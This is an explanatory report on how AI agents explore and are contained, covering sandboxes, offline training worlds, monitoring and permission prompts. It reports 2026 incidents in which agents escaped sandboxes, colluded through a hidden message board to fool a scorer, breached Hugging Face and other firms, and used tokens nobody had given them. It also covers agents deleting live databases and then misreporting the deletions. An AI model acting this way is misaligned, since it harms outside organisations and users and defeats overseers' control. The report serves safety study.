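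A developer therefore also needs a way to notice a failure and stop the agent. A simulated arm needs no such supervision, since nothing it does in the simulator can hurt anyone. In the system that OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the run. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 360 in the hour that these two steps allow. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored.

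### Language models that imitate tools

Some tools are too dangerous or expensive to put in a sandbox. A developer can't easily set up a spare bank or hospital. ToolEmu (2023) avoids this problem by imitating the tools. When the agent issues an instruction, a second model generates a plausible result from the tool's description, the instruction and everything that has happened so far. The agent reads this result and continues. Afterwards, another model assesses whether the agent did anything dangerous.

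For example, a tester could ask the agent to pay Anna's invoice. The imitating model could return a contact list with two people called Anna, and the tester would see whether the agent asks which one to pay. No money moves, and the tester doesn't have to write any banking software.

ToolEmu's initial benchmark had 36 toolkits and 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified could really happen. The rest were false positives, caused by an unrealistic imitation or a mistake by the judging model. The judging model marked even the safest agent as failing in 23.9% of cases. ToolEmu is therefore useful for finding cases that deserve a closer look, but developers shouldn't treat its failure rate as the rate to expect in real use.

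This method has the weaknesses of a simulator but lacks a simulator's fixed rules. The imitating model could list a file that the agent deleted three steps earlier, or accept an instruction that a real bank would reject. These mistakes matter less in a test than in training, where RL would reinforce any behaviour that exploited them.

More recent systems either base the imitation on recorded facts, as Chen and colleagues did with their simulated patients, or imitate less of the world. In Pan and colleagues' system, an inaccurate guess about an action's results affects only the estimate of risk.

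Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that imitating even a command line takes some specific training. Developers often train an agent on example sessions but score only the text the agent should write, not the terminal's output. After this training, the models were worse at predicting terminal output than before. Zhang and colleagues avoided this decline by scoring both the agent's text and the terminal's output.

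They then gave the models the same RL training and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The four-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict output solved 7.2% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6% for the one that had not. Of the eight-billion-parameter models, the one that had learned to predict output did slightly worse on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). It also seems to have kept a wider range of commands to try. An agent that can predict what a command will do might recognise a dangerous one before running it, but these experiments measured only whether the agents completed their tasks.

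### Wrong lessons and recognised tests

A sandbox can run real software, including an operating system, and still misrepresent the world. The task, the files and the grader are artificial, and actions don't have the consequences they would have outside the sandbox.

Suppose a training task requires an agent to look something up, but the search tool is broken. In 14 of 16 rollouts, the agent reports the fault and stops, as an employer would prefer. In the other two, it gets around a restriction to find the answer another way, and passes. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives each workaround an advantage of +2.65 and each honest report −0.38. GRPO reinforces each workaround more strongly because workarounds are rare. If half the rollouts had used one, the advantage would be only +1.

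Anthropic has found environments of this kind in its own training. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company said in October 2026 that it was fixing or removing environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. Part of the problem is that these careless environments treat a restriction only as an obstacle to reward, whereas in real use it often means that the agent's owner doesn't want it to do something.

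Accurate tasks don't help much if the agent recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. *Страховщики отказываются страховать ИИ-разработчиков, потому что не в состоянии просчитать риски*, a Russian article from APN about insurers and AI, describes a 2025 example involving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a test of whether it would agree with whatever a user said about politics, the model replied that it thought it was being tested and would prefer the testers to be honest about it. This example shows that a model can recognise an artificial conversation, but not how often it does so or whether it then behaves better.

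The error could be large, though. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of real sessions. If it recognises 80% of tests as tests and avoids the action in those, testers will measure a rate of 1%. In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, Leike and colleagues told the agent whether a supervisor was present. A language model may be able to work this out from clues such as an implausible company name or an office where nobody ever replies.

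More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but they can also lead a model to mistake real systems for part of the test. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. The model had been told it had no such access, so it reasonably took the real site for part of the exercise and attacked it.

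Developers want agents to be unable to tell a sandbox from the real world, so that their tests are valid. But an agent that has practised attacks on thousands of convincing fake companies has little reason to treat the next company as real. Stronger barriers reduce the damage if the agent mistakes a real company for a fake one, but they don't help it recognise the mistake. One partial remedy is to start tests from records of actual use, which contain fewer of the clues that reveal an invented scenario. OpenAI did this when it replayed sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved.

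### OpenAI's offline environments

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the live internet. It had paused their training in September, after an agent got online through a configuration error, and resumed it on 1 October.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but they now use them in an environment with no connection to the live web. OpenAI calls this environment an "offline world". Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* describes it as having an internal search index, copies of web pages and a message board through which agents can work together. An agent may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

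This design puts a simulated internet inside a sandbox, where a real browser loads copies of websites. *World of Bits* used a similar method in 2017, saving the traffic from real websites so that agents could practise on an offline approximation. The main aim was to make the tasks repeatable, because live websites change.

Repeatability is useful to OpenAI as well. If a live site went down during one of 16 rollouts, GRPO would treat that rollout as worse even if the agent had done nothing wrong. With saved pages, the differences between rollouts come mostly from what the agent does. The larger gain is in safety, because if an agent fills in a form on a saved page, nobody outside OpenAI receives it.

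The agents cannot use the internet, but they are not completely physically separated from it. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that researchers still direct experiments remotely. After an earlier incident in July, OpenAI had also kept some connections for collecting metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set other agents to look for weaknesses, they found some in almost every one of these services. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network rules.

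Complete separation would be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that research teams would more or less have to work inside the data centres, and he doubted that the benefit would justify the cost for a company that did this alone. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) repeats his remarks and also cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who pointed out that training runs need many outside resources and that thousands of researchers are constantly creating and changing environments. Each of these changes could introduce another configuration error.

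OpenAI therefore relies on several barriers, so that an agent that gets past one should meet another. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* lists restricted containers, virtual machines, network controls and monitoring. The agents that OpenAI used to test these barriers found ways out of virtual machines and ways to communicate between environments that should have been isolated. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The statement does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice, so monitoring remains essential.

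OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue these tests, and the results now form part of the safety case, a documented argument for whether a training run can go ahead securely. So far, the evidence that the new environments are secure comes from OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, found several other vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

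The loss is harder to measure. A saved copy of the web contains only the pages someone chose to save. If every page has ten links, an agent can follow up to 100,000 sequences of five clicks, and some of them will probably lead to a page that wasn't saved. Saved pages also go out of date, and they can't respond to anything new. A copy of a shop can display its products, but it can't take an order, run out of stock or refuse a card unless developers build a working imitation, which may be wrong in all the ways a simulator can be.

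Training on offline copies of websites may do the most harm to what an agent learns about consequences. On the live web, a submitted form can reach a stranger, and a purchase can be impossible to cancel. In an offline copy, submitting a form changes nothing outside, so an agent could learn that submitting one is a harmless way to see what happens. A grader could penalise careless submissions, but someone would first have to decide which ones were careless. OpenAI's announcement doesn't establish how well agents trained this way will handle real websites. UNN, relaying a report by TechCrunch, notes that nobody yet knows how the method compares with training on the live internet.

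Two weeks earlier, on 9 October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. According to the Tribune, the restriction lasts until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

OpenAI also presents its restriction as temporary. It says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, and that it will keep its models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget points out that the company didn't describe those safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to having them.

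## What happened when agents in training and testing reached outside systems?

OpenAI took its training offline because agents it was training or testing had repeatedly acted on other organisations' computers. Anthropic has disclosed similar cases. The 2016 paper's assumption that mistakes made in a simulator stay inside it did not hold for these sandboxes.

### Early signs in training

The trouble at OpenAI began in ordinary RL training, according to its technical report of 26 August 2026. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using several files stored online. The agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After working for a long time, it tried to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. It failed, but it left a file in the service, which many other agents also used.

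Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, in effect creating a message board. On 13 May, an agent with some web access used another person's exposed login token to look for the same file on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent in RL training at OpenAI had therefore reached an outside company's service about two months before the incident that made the news.

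OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser had far more authority over the computer than it needed, and used that authority to change the time. It received a positive reward for this. Out-of-bounds probing also became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that later did most of the damage.

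### The Hugging Face breach

The July incident happened during an evaluation on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from carrying out attacks. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

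On 8 July, agents got past the controls that separated them from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

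Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and by 20 July they had connected the two events. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

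Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. An internal team had seen agents using the message board in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. They shut it down and closed the route the agents had used. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day by a different route.

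OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It paused some other training for two weeks. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned RL runs were still on hold. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It now requires virtual machines and two independent layers of network controls for risky code, and it began building tools to let staff quickly halt a whole class of evaluations.

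### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early reports suggested the agents were trying to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them searching for solutions online.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after examining the incident for METR and Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a new message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

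Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack, so they had little use for stolen answers. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to learn how to fool this check from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

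Wijk and colleagues found that these agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks. They joined in because they thought the results would help the group, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Most of the evidence about motive comes from the reasoning that agents wrote while they worked. There was far too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of it. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI paid them nothing beyond free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but it chose the period they examined and could remove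 confidential details. Even so, the finding about the scorer explains why agents kept going after they had a way to produce every flag, which the theory of stolen answers doesn't explain.

### Did Anthropic's agents think the targets were real?

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, the earliest from April, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of, between them, three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments, had left internet access available.

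At first, all three models involved mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. They responded differently to evidence that the systems were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, it attacked the real company instead and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

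Mythos 5, a newer model, published malicious software in a public software package repository. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks were set to 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. The software stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

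The third model, an internal research model, broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. It later noticed that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the application was real, and stopped.

Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best but cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The three models faced different situations, and the research model may have seen clearer evidence. Mythos 5's mistake is more troubling in one respect, because it correctly identified the danger and then persuaded itself otherwise. Practice on convincing fake systems may encourage this kind of reasoning.

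None of the affected organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two that it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The intrusions might never have been found if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It has since promised to monitor evaluation records more closely and check suppliers more strictly. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

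### The escape during training in September

OpenAI's August improvements soon failed to keep an agent off the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent working on an information-search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Kahn mentions no damage to the chatbot or its operator. This was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since tightening its controls.

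Reports disagree about the date, but 20 September is probably right. OpenAI's own report on the incident gives that date, according to Kahn. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also points to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated news report, gives 2 September, probably because a zero was dropped from "20".

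OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. It then resumed training without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) confirms that this restriction still applies to frontier training.

A wider review of past activity has found many more cases. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though these were not necessarily all successful break-ins. Kahn reports that some incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images online.

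### Which of these cases were exploration?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats exploration as a way of learning, but most of the serious harm in 2026 happened during evaluations, when the models' weights weren't changing.

| Case | Stage | What the agents were after | Exploration in the 2016 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing files, May | RL training | Data to complete a task | Partly: successful workarounds can change the policy |
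| Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | How the scorer worked | A search for information, but the policy learned nothing |
| Anthropic's three incidents, April to July | Evaluation | The flag | No |
| Public chatbot, 20 September | RL training | Help with a search task | Partly, for the same reason as in May |

The agents in the training cases were looking for a way to finish their tasks and showed no interest in discovering which actions work. But when an agent tries to get around a restriction during RL training, the attempt serves as exploration, whatever the agent intends.

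At Hugging Face, the agents themselves were experimenting. Wijk and colleagues describe some that deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Several offered to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier one. Exploration often trades some reward for information, but here one agent risked losing reward while the others stood to benefit. The agents wanted the information in order to cheat, so the search was also a pursuit of reward.

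Better knowledge of danger would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agents at Hugging Face recognised that it was wrong. The robot in the 2016 paper, by contrast, doesn't know what will happen if it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Anthropic's agents were more like the robot because they didn't realise that their target was a real company, although they generally understood what an attack does.

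Harm can also appear at a different stage from the one that caused it. The agents that built the July message board ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the first board, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. This habit then caused harm in an evaluation. A developer that counted only the harm done during RL training, as the cost rate in Safety Gym does, would have missed most of the harm.

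### Errors to fix, or barriers that can't last?

One explanation of these incidents is that developers made ordinary mistakes in configuration and supervision, which better engineering can correct. Anthropic's cases support this most clearly. Its models found an open connection and used basic techniques, and the company considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, a fault in what the models were trying to do. Checking every connection before the tests would have revealed the problem. A clearer prompt might also have helped. OpenAI describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions using outside services. The agents had internet access but no explicit instructions about which uses were allowed.

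OpenAI's July incident also involved avoidable mistakes. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared one service and one set of credentials, about a fifth of their tasks may have been impossible, and staff allowed a suspicious evaluation to continue. The company's later tests suggest that simple precautions would have made a large difference. Adding the instructions and software that surround its released products reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

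The other explanation is that agents are becoming capable enough to get through any barrier eventually. The events of early July are good evidence for this. After OpenAI closed one route, agents found another within about two days through a previously unknown flaw. The company then rebuilt much of its security, but an agent got out again in September. When OpenAI set agents to attack the improved barriers, the agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining outside connection. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, in their pilot review, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

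Persistence matters as well as skill, as it did for the long-running model that posted its results in public. In the ExploitGym runs, the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. A rare success is also much more valuable when the agent that succeeds can tell the others. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%. If a better model raises each agent's chance to one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success rises to about 70%.

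This evidence doesn't prove that every barrier is temporary. Developers set agents to attack their own systems in order to find flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws it found, and that none offered an easy way onto the internet that its monitors would miss. To tell the explanations apart, a developer could have successive models attack the same barriers with the same amount of computing, before and after repairs. If repairs make escapes steadily rarer even for stronger models, developers are keeping up with the models' abilities. OpenAI has released findings from attacks on its own systems, but not a comparison of this kind.

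Together, the explanations account for the incidents so far better than any one of them does alone. The open connection in Anthropic's tests was plainly an error, but a model that couldn't attack anything would have done no harm with it. OpenAI's report makes the related point that a group of agents may find and use a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system. The better agents get, the fewer mistakes a developer can safely make, even if each one is easy to fix.

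OpenAI seems to have accepted some of both. It concluded in its November statement that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models", and it now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. It still relies on sandboxes and monitoring most heavily during training, because that is when it is least sure how a model will behave.

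## What changes when an agent explores during real use?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were no longer in training, but they still ran experiments and used the results. Agents working for ordinary customers do the same on a smaller scale whenever they run a command to see what happens.

### How an agent with fixed weights explores

A language-model agent chooses each action on the basis of everything it has read and done so far. Ye and colleagues write this as

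aₜ ~ π(· | o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₜ, g),

where g is the task, o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to step t, the earlier a's are the actions already taken, and π is the policy. Training changes π. In ordinary use π stays the same, but the history grows with every step, so the agent can act differently at step 20 from how it acted at step 1.

Suppose an agent has to count last month's orders. It queries a table called "orders" and gets an error because no such table exists. It then lists the tables, finds "orders_v2" and queries that. The agent has explored and learned without any change to its weights, and it has only read from the database. Another agent might respond to the same error by creating an "orders" table. It would also learn something, but it would change a system that other people use.

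The agent normally loses what it learns this way when the session ends, unless it saves notes such as the rules in Gallego's experiment. If a developer instead trains the model on records of its work, the weights change, and a habit picked up in one customer's system can affect every other customer. Exploration during a session can therefore also change the weights when customers let a company train on their sessions.

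Exploration within a task also doesn't decrease over time the way exploration during training does. Rainbow's random moves fell to 1% as it learned its gridworld, but a coding agent has to explore an unfamiliar system with each new customer.

Ye and colleagues argue that language-model agents often explore too little. They describe "premature exploitation", in which an agent acts on what it learned in training before it knows enough about the system it is using. In their test of free exploration, each model wrote a summary of what it had found, and Qwen3-4B then attempted tasks in the same world with that summary in its prompt. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 raised Qwen3-4B's average success rate by 8.6 percentage points, and summaries by GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0. Qwen3-4B's own summaries lowered it by 2.2 points, which suggests that an incomplete summary can be worse than none.

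However, more exploration isn't always safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Such a search changes nothing, but it can give the agent access that its user never meant it to have.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, nine days into the work, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration with real data and that he lost about 100 hours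 of work.

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and ran a command that makes a database's structure match the code. It thought the command was safe because the tool that manages the structure had reported "No changes detected".

If that explanation is right, the agent made a confident mistake. It ran the command because it took a tool's report as proof of safety, not to find out what the command would do. But the explanation has a gap, because the database already looked empty before the agent ran the command it blamed. Something else may have emptied it, or the agent may have misread a failed query.

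The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that no rollback was possible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked after all. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes a rollback that includes database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to it.

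Replit had used one database for both development and live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and Fortune (2025) reports that the company began to separate development and live databases automatically and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. With separate databases, the same mistake would destroy only a development copy, though the agent's judgement would be no better.

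### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, with a single command that took nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held live data. The agent found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

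On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from Crane's customers, who had no record of them. The latest backup Crane could use was three months old. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. It later recovered all of it, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident.

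When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The incident was partly exploration, because the agent searched for a token without knowing what it would find. But the deletion was an attempted repair based on an unverified belief, and nothing in either account suggests that the agent deleted the volume to learn something.

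Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions, where an agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges how far an action's effects will reach. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both. It used a token nobody had given it for the job and was wrong about which data the volume held.

Neither agent's explanation reliably shows why it acted. A language model generates such an explanation from the text in its context, which by then includes an angry user's questions. The PocketOS agent began by quoting an instruction never to guess, so its claim that it guessed may only repeat the rule's wording. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback in the same conversation. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume is better evidence, because Crane and Railway both published it.

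With that caution, both cases look more like what Ye and colleagues call premature exploitation than like reckless experiment. The agents had a fairly good idea of what deletion does, but they needed to look more before they changed anything. The PocketOS agent, for example, could have checked which environments used the volume before deleting it. In 2016, by contrast, the worry was that an agent would touch an outlet to see what happened.

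### Staying where mistakes can be undone

Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover explored only places it could return from. This rule suits software better than rough ground, because a computer can easily save a copy of its state to return to.

The simplest form is a snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment. Restoring it loses every change made since. With hourly snapshots, a failure at a random time loses half an hour of work on average, whereas PocketOS at first faced a gap of three months. A snapshot also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. Crane says Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

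Staging changes gives people a chance to catch a mistake before it does damage. Railway's website collects edits to a project, shows what they would change, and applies nothing until somebody confirms. Deletion can also be delayed. When people deleted a volume through the website, it already stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent used an older API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that API.

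Claude Code uses reversibility to decide how closely to check its agent. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, lets the user see and reverse the edits. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project. This is close to the bounded exploration that Amodei and colleagues described, with the project folder as the region where even the worst action does limited harm. Version control can't restore work that nobody has saved to it, so Anthropic now shows the classifier whether there is any such work before a command that could discard it.

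Undo can also make an agent better at its job. *STRATUS* (2025), a system from researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM that repairs faults in cloud services, groups an agent's commands into a transaction. If the service is worse afterwards, the system reverses the commands and tries another repair. On two sets of test faults, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. Undo let the agent try repairs that might fail, but it may account for only part of the gain because the comparison covers the whole system.

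Some actions can't be undone. A company can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient has already read the first one. A refund returns the money but doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, such as a missed rent payment. Disclosure is the hardest to reverse. Someone can change a leaked password but not a leaked medical history. Anthropic's scale of harm reflects this. An overwritten scratch file scores 0, deleted rows in a live database score 7, and a leak of a company's entire source code scores 10.

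An agent can take such an action just by persisting at an ordinary task. Inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it. The attempt was reasonable as a second way to share a file, but if it had succeeded, restoring a snapshot of the agent's computer would not have undone the publication.

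A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. A mail program that holds each message for ten minutes gives the sender ten minutes to cancel. But the delay only helps if someone notices the mistake in that time. People noticed the missing PocketOS database almost immediately, whereas a slightly wrong price could go unnoticed for much longer than 48 hours.

Restoring one system can also leave it inconsistent with others. After Crane loaded the old backup, his newest customers were missing from his database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. To reverse an agent's work completely, somebody would have to know every outside system it had affected.

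### Predicting a result before acting

An agent that can't undo an action can try to predict its result beforehand. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), by Gu and colleagues, tests this with a web agent called WebDreamer. The method relies on the language model's training on text about many websites, which often lets it predict what a button will do.

At each step, the model proposes several actions. For each one, it writes a short description of how the page would change, and it can predict a few further steps. It then scores how far each predicted course would advance the task. The agent carries out only the first action of the highest-scoring course, reads the real page and starts again.

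The alternative to WebDreamer was tree search, in which an agent clicks through the options and goes back when one turns out badly. That works on a practice copy of a shop, but on a live site, going back after placing an order doesn't cancel it. Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer did better than agents that acted without looking ahead. On practice sites, it was competitive with tree search and four to five times more efficient.

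Its scores measure progress on the task, so using it for safety would require a second score for harm, like Pan and colleagues' estimate of the worst likely harm. Prediction errors also accumulate with each step. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a five-step prediction is entirely right only 77% of the time.

The PocketOS agent needed to predict an effect that depended on a fact about one company's account, and this is where prediction from general knowledge is weakest. Pretraining can't supply such a fact. Deleting a staging volume usually affects only staging, so a language model would probably have predicted the same here.

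An agent can sometimes get a better prediction of what a change will do from the system itself. When a change is staged, the software that will carry it out shows the expected result for the actual account. The agent still has to interpret that result correctly. At Replit, "No changes detected" probably referred to the structure of the tables, but the agent treated it as an assurance about the data.

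### Do permission prompts work?

The usual safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent might explore too often or too fast for people to judge its actions, and recent figures from Claude Code support that warning.

Anthropic at first reported that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But about 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or set the program to stop prompting them about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

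A controlled study by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. Anthropic told 1,053 paid testers that they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused.

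The testers also got worse at blocking dangerous commands during a session, stopping about 17% of them early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures are Anthropic's own, published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for a classifier to catch. In an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17%. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

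The drop from 17% to 5% is a good reason to ask less often. In a session with 200 harmless actions, a person who reviews every action sees 200 needless prompts. If the system asked only about actions that the classifier's quick first stage flags, at the 8.5% rate Anthropic measured, the person would see 17 prompts.

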